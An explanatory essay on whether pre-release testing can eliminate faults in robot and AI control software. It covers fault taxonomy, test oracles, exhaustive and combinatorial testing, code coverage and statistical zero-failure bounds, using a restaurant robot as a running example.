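# Testing robot and AI control software before release: can it eliminate software faults?

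## What is being tested, and what counts as a fault?

Control software moves factory robot arms, delivery drones, self-driving cars and the robots that carry plates in some restaurants. Programmers write part of it by hand, and the rest comes from training on data. Before release, engineers run it many times, in simulation and on the real machine, and compare what the machine did with what it should have done. Developers test ordinary programs the same way, but a robot that misjudges a distance is more likely to injure someone than a program that crashes on a laptop.

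Whether software is free of faults and whether it is safe enough for its intended use are separate questions, and the answer to one does not settle the other. Software can contain hundreds of defects that almost never matter, while a single defect in the wrong place can hurt someone in the first week. Developers often confuse the two questions when they cite thousands of clean runs as evidence that a system is safe to release. The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a reference work on software engineering, warns against "unjustified confidence" in a series of successful tests. How much confidence the tests justify depends on whether a developer is using them to show that the software has no faults or that it is safe enough to use.

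### The control loop

Control software repeatedly reads the sensors, decides on a movement and sends commands to the motors. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robot testing, uses the example of a restaurant robot that takes orders, carries food to the tables and clears away dishes. It is a TIAGo, a one-armed wheeled robot made by PAL Robotics. One of its programs publishes readings from a laser scanner. Another combines those readings with the movement of the wheels to estimate where the robot is. The motion planner uses that estimate, a map and the positions of obstacles to choose a path, then sends speed commands to the wheels. These programs run at the same time but at different rates, so the timing of their messages can vary from one drive to the next.

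One of the control rates in the simulated robot-arm tasks of *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) is 20 cycles per second, which means a new action every 50 milliseconds, or 72,000 an hour. At that rate, a restaurant robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, the top speed Chur and colleagues allow theirs, would travel four centimetres between actions. Each action also changes what the sensors read next, so a small mistake can grow over many cycles. Testers therefore tend to judge a whole stretch of behaviour, such as one delivery, rather than single decisions.

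Some robots have a learned controller, also called a policy, which is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data. One large type, the vision-language-action model, turns camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and readings of the robot's own position into a short sequence of movements, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Such behaviour is "learnt instead of being carefully specified" (Gotlieb, Marijan and Spieker, *Testing Industrial Robotic Systems*), so testers do not know in advance exactly what the robot should do.

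### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in the software, whether or not it has caused trouble yet. Programmers usually call it a bug. A failure occurs when the system does not do what it should. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) describe how a fault leads to a failure. The fault first produces an error, which is a wrong value inside the system, and a failure follows only if the error reaches the system's outward behaviour. They call a fault dormant until it produces an error.

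*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) gives an example of a dormant fault in an AND gate, which should output 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. If a defect permanently holds one input at 0, the gate always outputs 0. That output is correct for three of the four input combinations, so the defect shows only when both inputs should be 1.

The same thing can happen in a line of robot code. Suppose the restaurant robot should make an emergency stop when its laser scanner and its camera both report a person close ahead, but a typing mistake leaves the camera's report permanently at "no person". The robot can no longer make that stop, but it still finds the kitchen, steers round chairs and reaches the right table. It could make ten thousand deliveries along empty aisles without revealing the fault.

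Tests reveal failures, which engineers then have to trace back to faults. According to the *SWEBOK Guide*, no theoretical criterion can determine in general which fault caused an observed failure, because several different changes to the code might each make the failure go away. The number of faults in a program is therefore less definite than it sounds. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) also notes that "fault", "error" and "failure" have different meanings in different standards. In the definitions it adopts from ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an error can also be the human mistake that led to the defect.

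### The specification and the test oracle

To call something a defect, we need a specification, which states what the software should do. For the restaurant robot, Chur and colleagues write it as a table of requirements. For example, the robot shall recognise hand gestures from people at a table and shall wait for confirmation that staff have loaded the food correctly. It should schedule its own recharging to keep at least 40 per cent of its battery capacity. The navigation requirement is that the robot shall reach set locations such as tables and the kitchen pickup point, shall not crash into people and shall not exceed 0.8 metres per second.

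From the navigation requirement they derive a test case:

- **Precondition:** the robot has power, its position estimate places it in the kitchen, and the navigation software has loaded the map of the restaurant.
- **Input:** a command to move to Table 3, in the form of the table's coordinates.
- **Expected outcome:** the robot plans a collision-free path, avoids obstacles that appear on the way and never exceeds 0.8 metres per second.
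- **Postcondition:** the robot stops within 0.3 metres of Table 3 and signals that it has finished.

Testers call whatever decides if the outcome was right the test oracle, and it can be a person, a rule or a reference result. For the speed limit, a short program can check the speed log for any value above 0.8. Obstacle avoidance is harder to judge. If a guest pushes back a chair, the robot might wait, go round it or turn back and take another aisle, and all of these may be acceptable. Chur and colleagues describe this unclear boundary between correct, acceptable and incorrect behaviour as a particular difficulty of robotics, and report that the right behaviour around pedestrians remains hard to define. An oracle can also be wrong, so a clean record shows only that it flagged nothing. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, a paper that applies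 older ideas from software reliability to AI systems, separates an actual failure from the judgement that one occurred, because a checking procedure can miss failures or reject acceptable outcomes.

The specification can be wrong too. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system breaks its specification, and also when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. Chur and colleagues say in their description of the restaurant robot's tasks that its speed must adapt when it carries food or liquids, but their table of requirements, which they call incomplete, has only the fixed limit. A robot that spills soup while taking a sharp corner at 0.8 metres per second still meets the speed limit in the table. Whether the spill reveals a software fault depends on whether one takes the task description or the table as the specification. A program could satisfy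 every listed requirement and still be unsafe, so a developer who could establish that it had no faults would still not have shown that it was safe.

### Test runs and the operational profile

A robot may operate all day without a natural break, so testers cut its operation into pieces. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define a run as one mapping from a set of inputs to a set of outputs, which testers can compare with the requirements. For a robot, a test run is one execution from a set starting condition to a judged outcome, such as a single delivery to Table 3. Musa and Ackerman point out that a successful run and a failed one may differ by only one input bit out of thousands.

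The operational profile records how often each kind of situation arises in real use. The software's failure rate, the expected number of failures per run, hour or mile, depends on both its faults and this profile. Zhao gives the calculation for the simplest case, in which the software always responds to the same situation in the same way and the oracle is accurate. The failure rate is then the sum of the probabilities of all the situations in which the system fails.

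The failure rate of the faulty emergency stop depends on where the robot works. In a quiet café, a person might step close in front of the robot in one delivery out of 10,000, which gives a failure rate of 0.0001 per run. In a crowded restaurant, this might happen in one delivery out of 100, which gives a rate of 0.01. The robot fails a hundred times as often in the restaurant, even though the software and the fault are the same.

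Counting faults is a poor way to measure reliability. Zhao compares 100 faults that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years with a single fault that causes one every five years. Together, the hundred rare faults add 0.02 failures a year, while the single frequent one adds 0.2. Removing the frequent fault would therefore prevent ten times as many failures as removing all the rare ones.

Safety also depends on how much harm a failure does. Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment, and reliability as continuity of correct service. A restaurant robot that overlooks one raised hand in five is unreliable, but the guest can wave again. A single collision with a child in a year of otherwise perfect service is much more serious. Judging whether a system is safe enough requires knowing how often it fails under the conditions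 of use, what those failures do to people, and what level of risk is acceptable.

The purpose of a test series also affects what a clean record shows. Zhao describes debug testing as testing in which engineers look for failures in order to remove the underlying faults, so they favour hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in service and choose cases that represent its intended use. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, in which the instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and acceptance testing to the driving examination. If engineers draw 10,000 runs at random from the operational profile and all are clean, they can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, called the zero-failure bound, whereas 10,000 clean repeats of one easy delivery would teach them a good deal about that delivery but little about the rest of the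 restaurant's day.

### The stages before release

Developers usually work up from small pieces to the whole machine. They begin with unit tests, which exercise one function or component in isolation. For the restaurant robot, an engineer might feed invented sensor readings to the obstacle detector and check its output. Unit tests are quick to repeat, and a fault found this early costs less to fix. Integration tests then combine several components, such as navigation, obstacle avoidance and the part that keeps the robot on its path. They typically reveal messages in the wrong format and programs that compete for the same resource.

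Next, the complete software drives a virtual robot in a virtual environment, which engineers call software-in-the-loop testing. Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, say that engineers can stage collisions, sensor failures and extreme weather without risk, and can replay the same scenario exactly after changing the code. But simulated friction, sensor noise and human behaviour differ from the real ones, which is known as the sim-to-real gap.

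In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the machine's real electronics run the software while the surroundings remain simulated. This can reveal delays and processor overload that a powerful desktop computer would hide. Testing other effects requires the physical machine, and *Physical AI* (2026) lists gripper friction, camera exposure and the complete robot's stopping response as examples.

Physical trials start in a controlled space. Jiang and colleagues cite an indoor drone arena at the Harbin Institute of Technology, 7 m by 7 m and 4 m high, where 16 cameras track every movement. Elsewhere, developers use safety nets and tethers. Supervised field trials follow in the kind of place where the machine will work. Very little is simulated by then. In the example rover mission in *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications* (2026), a fully automated real-world test would simulate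 only the people in the command centre who start the mission.

Limited release comes last. The SWEBOK Guide distinguishes alpha testing, in which a small selected group tries the product, from beta testing, which uses a larger and more representative group. The restaurant robot might work in three restaurants before the developer offers it to three hundred. Users report problems, but nobody controls which situations they encounter, so the quality of the evidence depends on how carefully someone records the failures and the hours of use. When engineers change the software at any stage, they repeat earlier tests to check that the change hasn't broken anything, which is called regression testing.

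Jiang and colleagues report that many commercial drone makers still rely heavily on real-world testing and skip the simulated stages because they lack time, money or equipment. The researchers consider this inefficient and hazardous, because early bugs then appear in a flying drone.

Academic research covers the stages unevenly. Chur and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and got 21,068 results on robots and tests. They screened titles and abstracts, discarded papers that were too short, inaccessible or off topic, and kept 198. They then added 49 by hand, mostly on topics the search had missed, for a total of 247. The selection involved a good deal of judgement. When pairs of them independently screened the same 60 titles, they agreed on only half, and afterwards they excluded papers by title alone only in obvious cases.

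Among papers mainly about the test environment, Chur and colleagues counted 43 on simulation and 13 on real-world testing. They put 41 papers on field-based testing in a separate category, test design methods, so comparing 43 with 13 understates how much physical testing researchers do. Only seven papers focused on integration tests and three on unit tests. Chur and colleagues consider this reliance on late tests of the whole system a problem, because when a complete robot fails, it is often unclear whether one component, an interaction or the overall design caused the failure. Their counts are weaker evidence about industry, because a company that tests its obstacle detector every night has little reason to publish a paper about it.

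## Can every case be tested, or a subset that stands in for all of them?

The fault in the restaurant robot's emergency stop can stay hidden through thousands of deliveries, but an engineer who tested the stopping rule by itself would find it in at most four tests, one for each combination of reports from the laser scanner and the camera. Exhaustive testing, which means running the software on every input or sequence of inputs it can receive, is easy for software this small.

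### Counting the cases

Suppose a function takes one 32-bit number, such as a distance reading. It has 2^32, or 4,294,967,296, possible inputs. At a million tests a second, a computer could try them all in about 72 minutes. If the function takes two such numbers, say a distance and a speed, trying every distance with every speed requires 2^64 tests, and the same computer would need about 580,000 years. Each extra bit of input doubles the number of tests, so a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more bits in the same time.

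In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made this argument about a computer at his university, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor doing a billion multiplications a second would need about seven months, but it would need about 10^22 years to test a 64-bit multiplier, which has 2^128 cases.

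A robot's controller has far more possible inputs than a multiplier. If the restaurant robot's scanner returns 360 distances per sweep, and the software records each as one of 1,000 values, there are 10^1080 possible sweeps. There are even more possible camera images, and controllers that learn from them bring further problems.

The software's estimate of where the robot is also depends on earlier sweeps, so the same sweep can call for different actions at different times, and testers have to try sequences of sweeps. Even if the input were only a yes or no for whether a person is ahead, read 20 times a second, a one-minute delivery would contain 1,200 inputs, which could form about 10^361 different sequences.

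Timing adds more cases to test, because several programs run on the robot at once. If two programs each take 20 steps, those steps can interleave in about 138 billion different orders, and the tester usually cannot choose the order. *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) describes how NASA's Mars Pathfinder began resetting at seemingly unpredictable times soon after it landed in 1997. Engineers found that the resets occurred only when the spacecraft was collecting a particular type of data and its medium-priority tasks exceeded a certain load.

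### What a complete sweep leaves open

Even when a tester can try every input, the results may hold only for the compiled version tested, not for every program compiled from the same source code. In *Exhaustive Testing is Not a Proof of Correctness*, Regehr wrote a C function that should return whatever whole number between −5 and 5 it receives, but left its body empty. He compiled it without optimisation and tried all eleven inputs, and every answer was right. When he compiled the same source code with optimisation and repeated the test, every answer was wrong, including 1,322,972,520 for −5 and 18 for 0.

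C does not define the result when a function ends without returning a value and the program uses that value anyway. In the first build, the input was most likely still in the part of the processor where the program looks for the answer, but in the optimised build something else was there.

Regehr concludes that the first sweep did not show that the C program was correct, though it might have shown that the compiled program was. But a compiled program can pass every test by relying on a defect in the operating system or the processor, and then fail on a machine without that defect. To show that the whole computer works correctly, a tester would have to try every input in every state that the hardware and operating system could be in. Regehr therefore says that passing an exhaustive set of tests may be a very compelling argument, but is not a mathematical proof. A reader replied in the comments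 that checking every case is a valid method of proof if you state exactly what you have proved. That seems right to me, and it is compatible with Regehr's example, since he had tested one build and the error would be to apply the result to another. A developer who sweeps a function on a desktop computer and then compiles it for the robot's own processor needs to repeat the sweep there.

Conversely, source code can contain a fault that no test of a particular build can reveal. Kuhn and Okun (2006), in *Pseudo-Exhaustive Testing for Software*, tested deliberately faulty versions of a program from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In one version, a list that should have had room for four entries had room for only three. The memory just after the list happened to be empty, so the fourth entry did no damage and the program behaved correctly. With a different compiler, the fourth entry might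 overwrite something important.

### Dijkstra's remark

After discussing the multiplier, Dijkstra wrote the now-famous sentence that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He dated the notes August 1969, and the sentence also appears in *Structured programming*, his working paper from the same month. Just before it in that paper, he explains that there are too many different inputs for anyone to demonstrate correctness by sampling them.

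The remark also assumes that the tester treats the program as a black box, looking only at its inputs and outputs. Dijkstra's lecture *On the reliability of programs* explains that the only way to be sure of a black box is to try all its inputs. An engineer who studies the internal structure can test fewer cases by arguing that if those work, all the others must work too. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, Dijkstra (1970) thought this approach could eventually reduce the number of necessary tests to zero, because programmers would establish correctness by reasoning before they ran anything.

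Taken literally, though, the remark has exceptions. Hillel Wayne lists several in his newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all. If it has infinitely many, the tester can narrow the claim, for example to dates within 10,000 years of today. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a correct answer for one member of a class implies correct answers for the rest, and test one member of each. *Toward a theory of test data selection* (Goodenough and Gerhart, 1975) proves that properly structured tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. The theorem is useful only if one can show that a given set of tests has the right structure, which is usually the hard part.

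So exhaustive testing can show that software has no faults when the inputs are finite and the tester has run every one, in every order that matters if the software has memory. The test oracle must also have judged every outcome correctly, and the build and environment in use must be the same as those tested. The stopping rule alone could meet these conditions, but the whole restaurant robot could not.

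### Testing all the small cases

Some software has no upper limit on the size of its inputs, but a tester can still try all the small ones, a method called bounded exhaustive testing. It relies on the computer scientist Daniel Jackson's small scope hypothesis, which holds that some small input is likely to reveal any given fault. For the restaurant robot, a tester could divide a patch of floor into a grid of 25 squares and check the path planner on all 2,626 ways of placing up to three chairs on it. These tests would miss a fault that appears only with four chairs in a row.

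Coppit, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing*, tried the method on Galileo, a tool NASA had begun to use to estimate how likely complex systems are to fail. Galileo takes a fault tree as input, which is a diagram of how the failures of individual parts combine into a failure of the whole system. The trees can describe spare parts, failures that trigger other failures, and cases where the order of events matters.

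The researchers limited the size of the trees and had a program generate every valid tree within those limits, starting with the smallest. They checked Galileo's answers against those of Nova, a slower program they had written separately, based on a formal specification. For simpler trees, they could also compare the answers with those from a second method of calculation in Galileo. When the answers disagreed, human experts worked out the correct one by hand, which was feasible because the trees were small.

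At first, the generator could not produce trees with more than three events. The researchers then had it produce only the outline of each tree and wrote a simple program to fill in the details. An early version of that program had faults and left out some valid trees, including those in which two parts of a system share a spare, so for a while the tests meant to be exhaustive missed important cases.

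They eventually tested all the trees with up to five events and no extra constraints, about 250,000 in total, in about a week. For trees with six events, Nova took two minutes each, and they calculated that testing them all would take 355 years. That implies roughly 93 million trees, so allowing one more event made the set several hundred times larger.

The tests revealed eight faults in Galileo, three in the specification, and three in Nova. One of Galileo's faults concerned a system with spare parts. When the first part failed and took the third down with it, the second should have taken over, but Galileo treated the whole group as failed and so overestimated the risk. The researchers had tested Galileo before, including some subtle combinations, but probably nobody had thought to try this kind of tree, and the answer wasn't obviously wrong.

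One fault in the specification took a weekend to track down. For a certain simple tree, Nova and Galileo's main method gave the same answer, but Galileo's other method gave a different one. The experts checked by hand and found that each method had done its own calculation correctly, although according to the published literature the two should always agree. An expert then reread the journal article that had established this and found an easily overlooked condition, that the parts must be sufficiently unlikely to fail. The tree did not meet that condition, so none of the programs should have given an answer. If the researchers had trusted the majority, they would have recorded a wrong answer as correct.

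After the tests, Coppit and colleagues were less convinced than they wanted to be that Galileo was correct for all trees. They also could not calculate a failure rate from the results, because small generated trees are not a representative sample of the trees engineers use.

### Combinations of a few inputs

Another way to choose a subset is to ask how many inputs must have particular values for a fault to cause a failure. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a recalled medical ventilator that could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and its flow was below 2.2 litres per minute, whatever its other settings. A tester could find this fault with one test that combined those two conditions, without trying every combination of settings.

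Rick Kuhn and his colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a testing method on this observation, which Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) call the interaction rule in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. Most failures come from a single factor or from two factors together, and progressively fewer come from three or more. A fault triggered by two factors together often sits inside nested conditions in the code. For example, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a failure that occurs only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300.

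The method works by packing many combinations into each test. Suppose the restaurant robot has three conditions to cope with, each of which is either present or absent: a person crossing its path, a full tray and dim lighting. There are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values. The pattern is one that Kuhn and colleagues give for three on-off switches:

| Test | Person crossing | Full tray | Dim lighting |
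|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four possibilities: no and no, no and yes, yes and no, yes and yes. Mathematicians call such a table a covering array. It would catch a fault that requires both a person and a full tray, because test 4 has both. If the robot fails only when all three conditions are present, the four tests miss the fault, because none of them has three yeses. To be certain of catching it, the tester needs an array that covers every combination of three values, which here means all eight tests.

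The reduction in tests grows with the number of inputs. For ten yes-or-no inputs, 13 tests cover every combination of values for any three inputs, while exhaustive testing takes 1,024. Kuhn and colleagues also consider a factory system with 20 controls that have 10 settings each. Testing all 10^20 combinations would take about three million years at a million tests a second, but fewer than 200 tests can cover every pair of settings.

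If a system has 20 controls with 10 settings each, the controls form 190 pairs, and each pair has 100 possible combinations of settings, for a total of 19,000. Every test sets all 20 controls, so it covers 190 of these combinations. If no test repeated a combination, 100 tests would be enough, but some repetition is unavoidable. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that one tool needs 180 tests.

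Larger combinations take more tests to cover. Covering every combination of four settings takes at least 10,000 tests by the same calculation, and Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo consider 20,000 realistic. If each test were a one-minute delivery by a physical robot, the pairs would take about three hours and the combinations of four about two weeks of continuous driving. Combinations of six would take at least a million tests, or nearly two years.

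The number of tests grows slowly with the number of inputs but quickly with the number of values each input can take. According to NIST, it is proportional to v^t × log n, where n is the number of inputs, v is the number of values for each, and t is the number of inputs in each combination. Going from 20 inputs to 40 adds about a quarter to the tests. Going from 10 values to 100 multiplies the tests for pairs by 100. NIST therefore recommends keeping each input below about 10 values, and says that hundreds of inputs are not a problem.

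### The failure data

The case for the method depends on the claim that few failures need many inputs. The NIST researchers and others examined several kinds of software to find out:

| Software | What the researchers examined | Origin of the faults | Share that one or two inputs could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 109 recalls from 15 years of US records | natural | 97% |
| Mozilla browser and Apache web server | bug reports on early releases | natural | more than 70% |
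| NASA scientific data system | 329 error reports from development and testing | natural | 93% |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance module | 38 faulty versions | planted | 53% |

The most complicated medical device failure needed four conditions, and no browser or server failure needed more than six. A single input was enough to cause 67 per cent of the failures in the NASA system and, according to a 2019 tutorial by SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, 65 per cent of those in the medical devices. Kuhn notes in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* that only the collision-avoidance study used planted faults.

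In their collision-avoidance experiment, Kuhn and Okun knew which faults were there to find. The program had 12 inputs, many with a large range of possible values, so the researchers chose between two and ten representative values for each, which left 230,400 combinations. They had 41 faulty versions of the program, but two pairs were equivalent and one version had the harmless list described above, which left 38. Tests that covered all pairs of values found 20 of the 38. Tests that covered all combinations of three found 28, those that covered combinations of four found 34, and those that covered combinations of five found all 38.

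The last figure is cumulative, however. The tests for combinations of five found only 36 faults by themselves, and the 11,094 tests for combinations of six found 37, so each series missed at least one fault that a smaller one had caught. Kuhn and Okun explain that their tool filled in any value that a combination left open, so a smaller series could contain tests that a larger one did not. But the tests for combinations of six should have caught any fault that six particular values always trigger. This suggests that at least one of the 38 faults depended on more than six values, and that the researchers found it partly by luck.

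### From six inputs to "effectively exhaustive"

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes tests of all combinations of four to six values as "effectively exhaustive", with the qualification "within reason". If no fault needs more than six inputs to trigger it, and the tests cover every combination of six values, then the tests will trigger every fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo acknowledge that nobody can know in advance whether the first condition holds for a new piece of software, and suggest relying on the history of similar systems. Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive", and NIST says that there is no guarantee of finding all defects.

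I am also cautious about the history because a failure enters a recall database only if somebody notices it, and its conditions can be counted only if somebody has worked out the cause. The medical device study began with 342 recalls, and 233 of them did not contain enough information to count the conditions. Failures that need an unusual combination of many conditions are harder to reproduce, so they may well be more common among those 233.

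Some evidence supports testing only combinations of a few values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo expected the faults left in released products to be harder to trigger than those found during development, but the faults in the medical devices were easier to trigger. NIST also reports that in multiple studies, tests for combinations of four to six values found every fault that exhaustive testing found. This is probably the best evidence for the method, though researchers can make the comparison only for software with few enough cases to test them all.

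The data also contain very little software that resembles a robot's. The closest example is the Remote Agent, a program that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human intervention. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report a study in which tests of all pairs found more than 80 per cent of certain bugs in the planning software, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. The study did not establish how many conditions were needed to trigger the bugs that the tests missed.

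Even if the rule held for robots, testers would have to overcome several practical problems:

- **Continuous values.** A distance can take billions of values, and the tester has to pick a few. The usual approach is to divide the range into classes, such as "near" and "far", and assume that the software treats every value in a class alike. Kuhn and Okun's values for one input included 399, 400, 499 and 500, which look like points on either side of the program's thresholds. A tester who did not know the thresholds might have chosen 200 and 700 and missed a fault between them.
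- **Sequences.** Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for real-time software and for anything that depends on the order of events. Their later guide has a chapter on arrays that cover different orders, but a one-minute delivery involves many more events than such an array could hold.
- **Timing.** The Pathfinder resets needed only two conditions, so in principle a test of pairs could have found them. But somebody would first have had to list the load from medium-priority tasks as an input, and find a way to set it.
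- **Judging the results.** Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this the most glaring problem of all. A thousand generated tests are of little help if nobody can say what the right outcome of each one is.

Testers have partial solutions to the last problem. They can look only for crashes, which takes little effort but misses software that keeps running and gives wrong answers. Programmers can put checks inside the code, such as one that speed stays within the limit. Kuhn and colleagues cite work on smart cards in which such checks found 80 to 90 per cent of the errors. Testers can also build a mathematical model of the software and compute the expected results from it, as Kuhn and Okun did, but somebody has to write the model, and it can be wrong too.

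### Code coverage

Developers also measure tests by how much of the code they run. Statement coverage is the percentage of the program's instructions that at least one test has run. Branch coverage is the percentage of possible decision outcomes that have occurred in testing, so 100% branch coverage means that every "if" condition has been true at least once and false at least once.

Coverage measures are good at showing which code has not been tested. If a robot made ten thousand test deliveries along empty aisles, a coverage report would show that it had never executed the instruction for an emergency stop. Such code deserves attention because Kuhn and colleagues cite NASA research which found that rarely executed code could have over 100 times as many faults per line as frequently executed code.

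Civil aviation applies a stricter criterion, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), to software whose failure could be catastrophic. Where a decision depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

A program can satisfy all three criteria and still have a fault. Suppose the specification requires the restaurant robot to stop for a person less than 2 metres away, and a programmer types 1.0 by mistake:

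```
if person_ahead and distance < 1.0:
    speed = 0.0
set_wheel_speed(speed)
```

The tester runs three tests:

| Test | Person ahead | Distance | Required | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.5 m | stop | stop |
| 2 | yes | 5 m | continue | continue |
| 3 | no | 0.5 m | continue | continue |

Test 1 executes all three lines, which gives full statement coverage. Adding test 2 makes the decision go both ways, which gives full branch coverage. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in whether there is a person. The outcome changes each time, so the three tests also satisfy MC/DC. All three pass, but the robot will keep driving towards a person 1.5 metres away. A covering array that used the same two distances would also miss this fault, because every combination of those values gives the right result.

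NIST recommends using branch coverage to check the tester's choice of values. If the tests include every combination of a certain size and some branch still hasn't run, the tester has probably left out a value that matters. In the example, a tester who tried only distances of 2 metres and 5 metres would never run the branch that stops the robot, and the coverage report would show this. Once the tester adds 0.5 metres, the report shows 100 per cent coverage even though the threshold is wrong.

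Coverage also cannot detect code that a programmer forgot to write. The three-line program has no instruction for adapting the robot's speed to what it carries, so a coverage tool has nothing to count as missing. Even testing every path through a program is usually not enough, as Goodenough and Gerhart showed by example. To notice the missing instruction, a tester has to compare the program with the description of what it should do, and try a delivery with a bowl of soup on the tray.

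## What does a long run of passed tests prove?

The tests in a covering array do not follow the operational profile, so engineers cannot calculate a failure rate from them. If they instead draw runs at random from the profile and none fail, they can calculate the zero-failure bound.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the restaurant robot fails on any one delivery with probability p. It succeeds with probability 1 − p, and it makes n clean deliveries in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean series takes a lot of luck. Statisticians usually discard every value of p for which that luck would have a probability below 5 per cent. The highest value they keep is the solution of

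(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence is very close to 3/n for a long series of n trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For a short series, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure. *Physical AI* puts the bound at 13.9 per cent after 20 robot trials without a failure, where 3/n would give 15.

Suppose 30 test robots make 100 deliveries each in a day without a failure. After these 3,000 deliveries, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1 per cent. The developer then puts 1,000 robots into service, each doing 100 tasks a day. If the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the fleet will fail about 100 times a day.

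The bound is the worst rate still plausible, and the true rate may be far lower. The table gives the probability of a clean test series for several true rates:

| True failure rate per delivery | Probability of 3,000 clean deliveries | Failures per day in a fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | less than one in a trillion | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 100 |
| 0.05% | 22% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 74% | 10 |
| 0.001% | 97% | 1 |

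A robot that fails once in 10,000 deliveries would pass this test about three times out of four. The robot with the typing mistake in its emergency stop has that failure rate in a quiet café.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the "95 per cent" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a series of tests with no failures would occur at most 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound, which would also depend on what one believed about the software before the test. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n instead of 3/n.

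A long run of passed tests puts an upper bound on how often the remaining faults, taken together, cause a failure under the test conditions. The bound shrinks as the run gets longer but never reaches zero, so a clean record of any length leaves room for faults. Three million deliveries without a failure, for example, bring the bound down to one failure in a million.

Testers can also calculate a bound on the failure rate when some runs fail. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying learned controllers, finds the failure rate above which so few failures would be very unlikely, and approves the controller only if that rate is below an agreed limit. One failure in 3,000 deliveries raises the 95 per cent bound from 0.1 to 0.16 per cent. Lowering it to 0.1 per cent again takes about 1,700 more deliveries without a failure, if the software stays unchanged.

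Serious harm has to be much rarer than an ordinary failed delivery, so showing that it is rare enough takes far more runs. The fleet of 1,000 robots makes 36.5 million deliveries a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet would cause no more than one serious injury a year on average, the developer would need three times that number, about 110 million deliveries, without a serious injury. The 30 test robots would take 100 years to make that many deliveries.

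### The chance of surviving as long again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how likely software is to run for another t hours without failing if it has already run for t0 hours without a failure.

They assume that the software fails at a constant but unknown rate λ per hour, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Since nobody knows λ, they use Bayesian statistics, which starts from a spread of belief over the possible values (the prior) and adjusts it in the light of the evidence. To represent ignorance, they give every value of λ the same weight. A clean stretch of t0 hours has probability e^(−λt0), so high values of λ lose most of their weight. After the test, the weight on each value is t0·e^(−λt0), where the factor t0 makes the weights add up to one. The chance of surviving another t hours is the average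 of e^(−λt) over these weights:

∫ e^(−λt) · t0·e^(−λt0) dλ = t0 / (t0 + t), with λ running from zero to infinity.

Software that has run without a failure for a given time has an even chance of running that long again without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has a 91 per cent chance of surviving the next 100 hours, an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance of surviving the next 9,000. A fleet accumulates operating hours quickly. If 1,000 robots with this software all start work at noon, there is an even chance that at least one will have failed by one o'clock.

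Littlewood and Strigini concede that the prior is rather unrealistic, and it seems pessimistic to treat a failure every minute as no less likely than a failure every year. They also looked at a common alternative, a prior meant to be weak enough for the data to determine the result, but with no failures in the data it gives weights that do not add up to a finite total. They argue that other ways of representing ignorance might change the answer somewhat but could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Equal weights also give a 95 per cent probability that λ is below 3/t0, which matches the zero-failure bound.

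### A test that lasts a million years

Some systems need far lower failure rates than a restaurant robot. A common requirement for airliners is that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even with a system this reliable, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems.

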